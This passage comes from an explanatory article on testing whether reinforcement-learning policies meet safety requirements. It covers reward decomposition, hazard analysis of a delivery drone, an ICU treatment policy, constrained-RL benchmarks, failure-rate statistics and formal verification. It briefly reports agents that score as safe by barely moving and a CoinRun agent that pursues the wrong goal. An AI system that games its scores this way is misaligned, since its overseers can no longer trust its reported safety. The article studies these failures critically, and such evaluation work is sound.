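They also introduced a measure called influence. It compares the direction in which training would adjust the chosen action with the direction it would take if component i were removed:

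Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total value without component i, λ is a step size, and ∇ₐ is the slope of the value as the action changes. Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, the formula reduces to λ|wᵢ|‖∇ₐQᵢ‖. Influence therefore depends on how steeply a component's value changes with the action. If a robot will collect 100 points for staying upright whichever way it steers, the upright component has a large value but no influence. A progress term that varies between −1 and 1 with the steering then determines where the robot goes. A component's fractional influence is its influence divided by the sum over all components.

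In one run of the harder Bipedal Walker, progress had the most influence on the agent's decisions except when the walker was about to fall into a pit and when it could no longer move forward and stood still. At those two points, the penalty for falling had more influence. The penalty also had more influence than progress early in training, and MacGlashan and colleagues used this to diagnose the walker's habit of standing still.

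In Lunar Lander, the influence of the crash penalty started high and then fell, while the shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large share. When the lander is well clear of danger, the penalty has little influence because a slightly different thrust hardly changes the risk of crashing, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the finished agent neglects safety. A low influence just before a crash would be much more worrying.

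MacGlashan and colleagues corrected the lander's impossible positive crash values by capping the targets at zero and penalising positive predictions. The agent flew no better, but its values became easier to interpret.

### When will each component arrive?

A component value adds up all the future reward expected from that component, so it doesn't show how soon a penalty is likely to occur. With a crash penalty of 100 and γ = 0.99, a crash value of about −10 could mean a 10% risk of crashing immediately or a 27% risk of crashing 100 steps from now.

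*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits the value by time step as well as by component. The method learns how much of a component the policy will collect over the next step, the next two steps and so on, up to a chosen limit. Subtracting each figure from the one after it, and undoing the discount, gives the amount expected at each step. If the analyst tracks an event instead of a reward, the result is the probability of the event at that step. The method can learn from another policy's data, so it works on a policy already trained and covers actions that the policy would not choose.

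The test used a simulated taxi that consumes fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was predicted to pick up its passenger at steps 4–5 and drop them off at steps 9–10. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first and begin the pickup around step 18. In another state, the trained policy moved south despite a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east carried a comparable risk and made the trip longer. The total value would show that south was better, but not that the taxi had about an even chance of running out of fuel.

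Ruggeri and colleagues describe the predictions as accurate, and on average they were. The mean squared error in the predicted probability of failure was about 0.000004 for the actions the policy chose. But the largest error was about 0.17 for those actions and 0.34 for actions it did not choose. They also report that the errors were mostly underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when the event is a failure.

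### Do these explanations help people?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted which of four areas it would attack at each of 14 decision points. After each prediction, one group saw only the agent's move. The other groups also saw bars showing its component values, saliency maps showing which parts of the input affected those values, or both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

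People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw the bars, with or without the saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The effect of the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's moves. At three decision points, the group with neither explanation did best and the group with both did worst, apparently because they had too much to take in.

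The eight participants who noticed an error in the agent's values had all seen the bars. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it attacked enemies. It had learned its values with drSARSA, which takes into account the random attacks made during exploration, but the finished agent no longer made those attacks.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies. After screening, 127 participants judged highway-driving agents and 159 judged Pac-Man agents. They ranked each agent's priorities, such as speed against keeping to the right-hand lane. Some saw component bars with still images, and others saw short videos without bars. The researchers chose the scenes either at random from the agent's runs or with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments when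 the choice of action matters most.

The bars improved the rankings in both the highway study (p = 0.014) and the Pac-Man study (p < 0.001) when shown with randomly chosen scenes. HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve the rankings overall. In the highway study, people's confidence was about the same in every condition, so it did not indicate whether they had understood the agent.

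The Pac-Man result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Septon and colleagues based the correct rankings partly on the agents' values, which were also what the bars displayed. They also trained the agents with HRA, so the bars showed what went into each choice but did not predict what the agent would collect. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward-based explanations may help laypeople understand a policy, but that further steps are needed before anyone can act on them.

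Neither team asked participants to tell a safe policy from an unsafe one. The eight people in Anderson and colleagues' study found a fault in the agent's predictions, but the agent appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. In the highway study, every agent lost 3 points for a crash, but the bars showed only lane changes, speeding up and keeping right, not crashes.

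## How is a safety subgoal tested in a hazard analysis?

Engineers can use hazard analysis to decide what a policy's safety score should measure. They start from the harms they want to prevent and work back to the behaviour that could cause them. This gives them a list of safety subgoals, which are requirements that the policy should meet whatever else it achieves. Senczyszyn and colleagues did this for a simulated delivery drone that should stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and then tested how the trained policy behaves around them.

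### From a loss to a requirement

The RL-STPA method adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers use STPA in transport, energy and defence, according to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, so the analysis also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes may work exactly as their software specifies and still cause an accident if they engage during take-off.

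Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, define the main terms, shown here with examples from the drone study:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable | A person is injured |
| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions | The drone is too close to an obstacle |
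| Constraint | A condition that the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard | The drone stays at least 0.25 m from obstacles |
| Unsafe control action | A command, or a missing command, that leads to a hazard in a particular context | The drone approaches a tree and doesn't steer away |
| Loss scenario | The causes that could lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard | The policy had too little practice in wind |

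The difference between a hazard and a loss matters for the drone results. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas and the wind carries it away from the nearest town, there is a hazard but no loss of life. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so they count the release as a failure even when nobody is hurt. Most constraints forbid a hazard, but some specify what must happen if one occurs, such as detecting that two aircraft are too close and steering them apart.

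To find unsafe control actions, the analyst draws a diagram of the system's controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, mistime it, stop it too soon or continue it too long. For an aircraft's automatic brakes, the answers include not braking after landing, braking during take-off, braking too late after touchdown, and releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed down. Each answer has to state the context, because the same brake command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

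The analyst also records which hazard each unsafe action leads to and which losses each hazard leads to. These links show which harms a test score relates to. For example, a score for distance from obstacles measures a constraint that prevents a hazard (flying too close) that could lead to a loss (an injury). An analyst can check a composite reward in the same way. A shaping term may have no link to any hazard, but a hazard with no reward component or held-out measure is not being scored.

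### Dividing the mission instead of the controller

Engineers can verify a conventional drone's perception, path planning and motor control modules separately. A neural policy maps sensor readings directly to actions, so it has no obstacle-avoidance module to examine and may never issue a distinct command to avoid a tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that analysing every combination of state and action quickly becomes intractable when both are continuous.

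Researchers have dealt with the missing modules in several ways. Qi and colleagues model what the network's layers do and also analyse the data and development process behind it. In *Autonomous Quadrotor Landing using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Polvara, Patacchiola and colleagues trained one network to find a landing marker and another to descend to it, mainly because a single network failed to learn both tasks. The split also gives an analyst two controllers to test.

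Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, leave the network whole and add a safety system around it. They analysed a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A separate program checks each network command, passes safe ones on unchanged, and replaces an unsafe one with the closest command that satisfies the safety constraints. An analyst can examine this program even if the network remains opaque. The study produced requirements for a future test but no flight results, so it doesn't show how well the arrangement works.

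RL-STPA divides the mission into phases. The analyst can identify the phases by time, by grouping states with similar network activity, or by asking experts. The agent still trains on the whole mission, because Senczyszyn and colleagues want it to discover strategies that balance all the objectives. After training, they test it on each phase separately.

The drone's phases were identified from successful flights: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Failed flights may contain situations that never occur in successful ones. The study lists failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre as a hazard, but no phase is devoted to recovery. Testing phases separately can also miss problems where they overlap, such as when the drone has to avoid a tree beside the landing spot while descending.

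### What the drone was trained to do

The simulated drone is modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a quadrotor, and has a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with a laser. It has to carry a package through a forest and deliver it within 0.5 m of a target. It may fly at up to 15 m/s and must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles.

Senczyszyn and colleagues list four losses: death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and mission failure. The three hazards are failing to recover from a manoeuvre, coming too close to an obstacle, and failing to reach the destination. Both of their constraints concern obstacles. The drone must keep the minimum separation, and if it comes closer, something must detect this and act to prevent a collision. They report no test of the second safeguard, and they state no constraints for the other two hazards.

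They trained the policy for 20 million time steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy learned the whole mission from one reward, which they say covers the mission's objectives and basic safety constraints. They derived the reward from two earlier studies of drone landing but don't give its formula.

One source, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategy for UAV Autonomous Landing on a Platform* (Jiang and Song, 2022), gave each moment of the flight a score that fell by 100 points per metre from the landing pad and by 10 points per m/s of speed. Large control commands also lowered it, and a gentle touchdown raised it. The reward at each step was the change in this score. The other source was a 2018 paper by Polvara and colleagues. In their 2017 account of the landing work, the descending drone earned +1 for reaching the target zone,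 −1 for coming down outside it, and −0.01 at every other step.

Neither of these rewards has a term for distance from obstacles, and neither training environment had obstacles. Jiang and Song turned off collisions with the landing pad because crashes made the simulator hard to reset. The drone's new reward may have included a penalty for collisions, but it apparently had none for flying too close to obstacles.

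If the drone's reward kept the landing terms, it may even have encouraged close passes. Without discounting, Jiang and Song's reward depends only on the start and end of the flight, like a potential-based shaping term, so a wide detour and a close pass that end in the same state receive the same total. The discount that Senczyszyn and colleagues used (γ = 0.99) and a penalty per step both favour quick routes, and the quickest way round a tree usually passes close to the trunk.

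### Scoring the distance from a tree

The obstacle-avoidance test, which combines an isolated subtask with a held-out measure, requires the drone to fly past a tree to a target on the far side. The baseline test consists of 20 episodes. Senczyszyn and colleagues score the drone's distance with the formula

Penalty = −5(d_thresh − d_lidar) / d_thresh

where d_thresh is the minimum separation and d_lidar is the distance that the drone's sensor measures. With a threshold of 0.25 m, a drone 0.20 m from the tree scores −5 × 0.05 / 0.25 = −1. Other distances give:

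| Distance from the tree | Penalty as printed | Penalty capped at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −5 | −5 |
| 0.20 m | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 m | +5 | 0 |

As printed, the formula gives a reward instead of a penalty beyond the threshold. If the analyst adds up the scores over a run, one time step at 0.50 m cancels five steps at 0.20 m, and a drone can offset a near-miss by spending more time far from the tree. Capping the penalty at zero solves this. Senczyszyn and colleagues may have applied the formula only below the threshold, but they don't say so.

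Even the capped penalty depends only on the current distance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft can be at a permitted distance but closing too fast to avoid a collision. Similarly, a drone flying at 2 m/s towards a tree 0.60 m away gets no penalty, although it will cross the 0.25 m limit in less than 0.2 seconds unless it turns or brakes.

RL-STPA recommends testing policies with noisy or delayed sensors. If the analyst computes the score from the drone's own faulty LiDAR readings, the fault affects both the drone's behaviour and the measurement of it. In simulation, the analyst can avoid this by computing the score from the true distance.

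### Success rates and broken constraints

Senczyszyn and colleagues repeated the test with a single tree and increasing wind:

| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the drone failed in two of 20 runs, compared with nine failures in the 9 m/s wind. The strongest wind was faster than the drone's 15 m/s speed limit, so some of the failures in that wind may reflect the limits of the aircraft as well as the policy. Flying a conventional controller in the same wind would help to separate the two causes.

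In the test with one tree and no wind, the drone reached the other side in all 20 runs, but it broke the minimum separation on the way. The success rate alone would not have revealed this violation.

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures with three trees to avoidance that was too weak, and those in the 9 m/s wind to avoidance that was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. Their list of unsafe control actions includes only weak avoidance, which they put in the category for actions that stop too soon or last too long. Leveson and Thomas put the strength of a command in a different category and advise analysts to check for both too little and too much. Because of this mix-up, the list has no entry for the drone turning back towards the target before it has cleared the tree.

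"Too weak" also describes what the drone did without explaining why. In STPA, a loss scenario should give the cause. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest that the agent failed in wind because it had too little exposure to such disturbances during training. They acknowledge that their method can find correlations between conditions and failures but gives only limited insight into what causes a network's decisions.

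### Was the drone safe without wind?

They conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to the baseline, with obstacles that don't vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. This contradicts their own analysis, which required the drone to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. The drone came closer than that even without wind. They note that the violation did not lead to a loss scenario, but in STPA a hazard counts whether or not a loss follows. A gust, a branch or a small error in the distance measurement could turn the same pass into a collision.

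The conclusion would be easier to defend if "safe" meant only that the drone completed the test. Even then, one run in 20 failed at 4.5 m/s, which is within the stated safe range. The test conditions also hardly represent the mission. A forest contains trees of different sizes, often close together, and the success rate had already fallen with a cluster of three.

They also don't report the penalty scores, the smallest distance from the tree or the number of runs in which the drone came too close, so readers can't tell how serious the violations were. Passing the tree at 0.24 m and at 0.02 m would both count as violations, but the second is much closer to a crash. Twenty runs are also too few to show that collisions are rare.

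The study gives some evidence for testing parts separately, because a distance check revealed a problem that the success rate did not show. It gives much weaker evidence that this drone is ready to fly.

### Adding the missing penalty

RL-STPA feeds its findings back into training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added a penalty for coming too close to obstacles and further training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level. They left the results for a later paper, citing lack of space, so it is unknown whether the retrained drone stays far enough from obstacles.

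Another drone experiment shows that adding a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet the requirement. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Crazyflie that learned to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of them moving towards it. One version used PPO with penalties for entering an obstacle's safety margin or being on course to enter it within half a second, and a further penalty for collisions. The policy still gave up safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made training unstable. The paper promotes a competing method and acknowledges that more careful tuning might have made the PPO policy safer.

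The distance score was a held-out measure in the first test, but with the penalty added, the retrained policy has learned to improve it. The next test therefore also needs another measure, such as the smallest true distance in forests the drone has not seen before.

### A treatment policy tested before and after retraining

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) went further and reported results from before and after the change. It examined the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The study used a different safety method, AMLAS, which also starts from hazards and turns them into constraints on what the policy may do.

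With help from clinicians, they defined four kinds of unsafe decision:

- giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low, which suggests too little blood volume
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated too much

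The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Festor and colleagues added a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a size they found by trial and error, and retrained the policy on the same hospital records. They then counted unsafe decisions across 984,269 data points:

| Who made the decisions | Unsafe decisions | Share of all data points |
|---|---|---|
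| Human clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained policy made about 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original policy. The penalty changed its behaviour, but the policy still made almost 19,000 unsafe recommendations, so it would not satisfy a constraint that forbids them entirely.

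The overall rates also don't show how often each decision occurs in the situations where it is possible. Low blood pressure appeared in only 2.9% of the data points, but in 53.7% of those, the clinicians gave no vasopressors and little or no fluid.

The counts also do not measure what would have happened to patients if clinicians had followed the recommendations, because Festor and colleagues only compared the recommendations with past records. Some decisions that they labelled unsafe may have been deliberate, such as leaving low blood pressure untreated at the end of life or raising blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages. Festor and colleagues counted unsafe decisions in the training data, where the policy had learned to avoid decisions that met the same definitions, so the improvement may be smaller with new patients.

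They estimate that the policy's value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, and describe this as a slight loss of performance. But the second figure includes the new penalties, so the fall could come from penalties for the remaining unsafe decisions, worse expected survival, or both. Scoring both policies on the survival component alone would show whether the safer policy was expected to save fewer patients.

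## When does a good score show that a safety subgoal is met?

A safety subgoal such as the drone's minimum separation of 0.25 m applies to every flight, but a component return is usually an average over flights, and different behaviour can produce the same average. Suppose an analyst caps the separation penalty at zero and applies it once per run, at the drone's closest approach to the tree. Under policy A, the drone passes the tree at 0.24 m every time and loses 5 × 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.2 points per run. Under policy B, it stays at least 0.25 m away in 96% of runs and hits the tree in the other 4%, losing 5 points each time, so it also loses an average of 0.2 points per run.

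| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Runs that break the 0.25 m limit | 100% | 4% |
| Worst run | −0.2 | −5 |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | −0.2 | −4 |

Both policies fail the requirement. B has the lower violation rate, although it crashes and A is only ever a centimetre too close. A scores better on the last two rows.

An average score can show that a safety subgoal is met in one case. A capped penalty never rises above zero, so if its true average is exactly zero, the policy has no chance of breaking the limit. However, a test gives only the average of the observed runs.

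### Choosing a measure

The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the limit. It doesn't measure severity, so it suits a requirement where every breach counts the same, such as never entering a closed area.

The worst result across test runs is a suitable score when a single severe failure is unacceptable. But it only shows that the policy can do at least that badly. More runs can make the worst result worse but not better, so a fair comparison of two policies needs the same number of runs for each.

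The average of the worst runs, or conditional value at risk, is useful when severity varies and the rare severe cases matter most. The analyst has to choose how many runs count as the worst, and the result depends on that choice. For policy B, the average is −5 over the worst 4% of runs and −0.4 over the worst half. The average also uses little of the data, since the worst 5% of 100 runs is only five runs.

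Some requirements concern order and timing, such as the drone study's rule about what must happen once the drone is too close to an obstacle. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe how researchers use it to specify what a policy should do over a whole run. In linear temporal logic, the two drone rules could be written as

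G(d ≥ 0.25)

G(d < 0.25 → F avoid)

where d is the distance in metres, G means "at every time step", F means "now or at some later step", and "avoid" stands for an evasive manoeuvre. The second rule sets no deadline, so an evasive manoeuvre a minute later would satisfy it. Some variants of the logic add time limits. Each run either satisfies a formula or breaks it, so the analyst can again report a violation rate.

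### Keeping the cost out of the reward

Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from the reward during training as well. The designer defines a cost c, which is zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, and sets a limit on it, here called k. The aim is to

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗr(sₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗc(sₜ)] ≤ k

Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward generally can't reproduce this kind of goal. Lagrangian methods, a common way to train for it, use the reward r − λc and adjust the weight λ during training. They raise λ when the cost c is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. The designer sets the limit, and the algorithm looks for a weight that meets it.

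OpenAI introduced Safety Gym, an early set of test environments for such methods, in 2019. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym's simulated robots, which have to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. Other researchers have since extended Safety Gym into Safety Gymnasium, where a typical cost limit is 25 per episode.

The limit still applies to an average. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object that a positive limit makes no sense when any violation would be catastrophic, because it explicitly permits some. They set the limit to zero and compared their own method, SB-TRPO, with ten existing ones. As well as average reward and cost, they reported the share of episodes with no violation at all. These are some of the results for Point Goal, a navigation task, at its hardest level:

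| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

No method came close to zero cost on this task. SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had almost the same average cost, but SB-TRPO had violations in 32% of episodes and TRPO-Lagrangian in 21%. On another task, in which a simulated swimmer has to keep to a speed limit, CUP was safer than SB-TRPO by average cost (0.14 against 0.87) but less safe by the share of episodes without violations (90% against 98%).

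These figures are averages over the last 50 episodes of five training runs, so they compare training methods and don't assess any one finished policy.

An agent that meets a benchmark's cost limit isn't necessarily safe, because researchers often choose the limit to suit the benchmark. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) explains that they usually set it for each task according to difficulty, so that the results remain informative. In its experiments, a limit of 20 on every task reduced returns on two of them to near zero for all methods. Varying the limit therefore makes sense when comparing algorithms, but a safety requirement should stay the same even if no current method can meet it.

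*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first checks which methods stay within the cost limit, then compares rewards among those. This order is sensible because a high reward can't make up for exceeding the limit.

### How many clean runs are enough?

The drone's 20 successful runs past a single tree still leave room for a high failure rate. If a policy fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

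p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Failure rate still open |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent has no failures in n runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is more than a few dozen. An analyst therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

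The usual error estimates don't help here. After 20 runs without a collision, the average collision penalty is zero and so is its standard error. The bootstrap gives the same false certainty, because every sample drawn from those runs is also free of collisions.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst tests one fixed policy. If a developer finds a failure and retrains the policy, the count starts again, because the earlier runs describe a different policy. Choosing among many candidates causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests 50 policies that each fail in 10% of runs. Each policy has a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without failing, so about six will show no failures. The developer should test the chosen policy again on new runs.

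*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company for which one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles without a fault. The company would have to drive the car at least that far to be reasonably confident that it was worth using. By the formula above, 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without an accident.

Even in simulation, finding rare failures can take too long. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, a typical one fell once per 110,000 episodes. A tester would have to run it for more episodes than it had trained on to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

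### Looking for failures on purpose

Most random tests put the agent in easy situations. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent was to fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples of failure, so they trained this network on records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often.

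To find a failure, they drew a large number of starting conditions at random (1,000 for a driving task and 10,000 for the humanoid), picked the one with the highest predicted risk, and ran the agent from there. They repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents:

| | Random testing | Guided search |
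|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

In agent-by-agent comparisons of the two methods, the median saving was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Finding a fall took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

Such a search, like a test made up only of encounters with people, overstates how often the agent fails in normal use. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling. They chose each starting condition x with probability proportional to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is how often it normally occurs and f(x) is its predicted risk, and then gave the over-represented conditions less weight. Each run needs only one correction, so the weights don't multiply at every time step as they do when an analyst re-uses another policy's logs. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor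 of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

They also used these estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. With random testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed by the end of the test, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

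The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old faults and introduces a new one, the predictor may steer the search away from it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated failure rate will then often be too low. The search can therefore prove that the agent can fail, but finding no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate.

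Later researchers have tried to map whole regions of states where a policy chooses unsafe actions, so that developers can retrain the policy in those regions or keep it out of them. Marzari and colleagues say that rare failures over long runs are still an unsolved problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly exaggerate the risk. The drone study used a fixed grid of test conditions, and Senczyszyn and colleagues leave a search focused on high-risk regions to future work.

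### Safe because it does nothing

A drone that never takes off gets a perfect separation score because it never hits a tree, and more runs will not reveal a problem. An analyst therefore has to read every safety score alongside a measure of task success.

Trained agents do behave this way. In the Point Goal results above, CPO had the highest share of clean episodes but a negative average reward. Wagner and colleagues note that the reward in this task can become negative if the agent moves well away from the goal. In a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward without breaking a speed limit, a method called C-TRPO had no violations and an average reward of 4.2. SB-TRPO also had no violations, to the nearest percentage point, but its average reward was 860. The C-TRPO robot probably kept to the speed limit because it hardly moved.

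*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports a similar pattern on an easier version of Point Goal. Two methods had 91% lower cost than an agent trained without constraints, but earned only 14% and 20% of its reward. The paper's own method, SafeQIL, was similarly safe and earned 46%.

Wagner and colleagues use a small example to explain how training can produce such timid agents. When a policy exceeds its cost limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. In the example, a robot can do its job only in the next room, where one action is safe and another is dangerous. Staying out of the room lowers the cost immediately, so the robot may never get enough practice at choosing the safe action. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the largest available cost reduction (75% in the main experiments),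 so the update can also improve task performance.

A good score that combines safety and success doesn't necessarily show that an agent is safe. Wagner and colleagues use a combined score called "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. On Point Goal, a method called FOCOPS had a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO (2.2 against 1.6), although only 34% of FOCOPS's episodes were free of violations. A violation can even improve the score when an episode's return is negative, because the return is then counted as zero.

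Reporting two separate percentages is better, but as with the plans and answers in *AUDITPLAN*, it doesn't show how often the two results occur together. The analyst should therefore also count the runs in which the robot completes its task without a violation.

### When the conditions change

An agent can also score well because its actual goal happens to coincide with the intended one in the test environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

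When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. It had apparently learned to move to the right. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a loss of capability, such as the drone's trouble with strong wind.

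In the original levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event, so no score from those levels could have revealed the problem. The reward itself was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. A good score on a safety component can be misleading in the same way. If every person in a robot's training environment wears a yellow vest, the robot may learn to avoid yellow vests instead of people. Its collision score will be excellent until it meets someone in a grey coat, and adding more runs with people in yellow won't expose the flaw.

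Component value functions may not help either. Langosco and colleagues found that the value network that had guided the agent's training predicted high reward at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Its values also didn't match the agent's own goal. The network gave the highest value to standing just in front of the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

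More varied training greatly reduced the failures, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports success with an algorithm that kept learning in the new levels without any reward information there.

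These remedies worked in a simple game where the researchers already knew which two features to separate. In a safety test, the analyst has to guess which features the policy might have confused and vary them one at a time. The CoinRun agent would have failed such a test immediately, but only if the analyst had thought to move the coin.

### Proving that a policy is safe

Formal verification can cover every case in a defined set instead of a sample. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. Its network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The analyst specifies a range of sensor readings that allows for noise, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that "forward" never gets the highest score in that range.

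One approach searches for a reading that breaks the rule and returns any it finds as a counterexample. Another calculates limits on the network's outputs. Suppose these limits put the score for "forward" between 1 and 3 and the score for "left" between 4 and 6. "Left" then always scores higher, so the rule holds for every reading in the set. If the limits for "forward" were 1 and 5, the ranges would overlap and the result would be inconclusive, so the verifier would split the set of readings into smaller parts and check each one.

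In the worst case, the work of verifying a network grows exponentially with the network's size. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on small networks for tasks such as Lunar Lander, balancing a pole and avoiding aircraft collisions. On one of the collision-avoidance tasks, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find every unsafe input, while a faster method took 0.3 seconds but found only about 90% of the unsafe region. On Lunar Lander, the fast methods found about three-quarters of the unsafe region. These partial results may be enough to guide retraining.

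Checking single decisions also doesn't guarantee a safe run. Small errors can add up over many steps, and a drone may reach a state from which no action can prevent a collision. Verifying a whole run requires a model of how the environment responds to each action. The verifier uses this model to calculate which states the system could reach at each step, and its estimates become more conservative for later steps. Rules written in temporal logic make the calculation even larger. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for verification over many steps.

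Modern policies are even harder to verify. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type. Policies with memory are hard to verify because their actions depend on everything that has happened so far. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add operations that break the mathematical assumptions of many verifiers.

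A proof holds only for the conditions the analyst specified. If the range of sensor readings leaves out fog, or the drone model leaves out wind, the proof doesn't cover those conditions. Formal verification is therefore most useful for small networks, such as collision-avoidance controllers, that have a precise requirement and a well-understood environment.

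## How can the total rise while an important part gets worse?

When a trained policy does badly on one component, the cause is often how training combined the components. An algorithm that uses only the total can raise it by improving the easy components while an important one gets worse. Several 2026 studies measured this in language models, where each response gets a handful of scores that are simple to log.

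### Different responses with the same total

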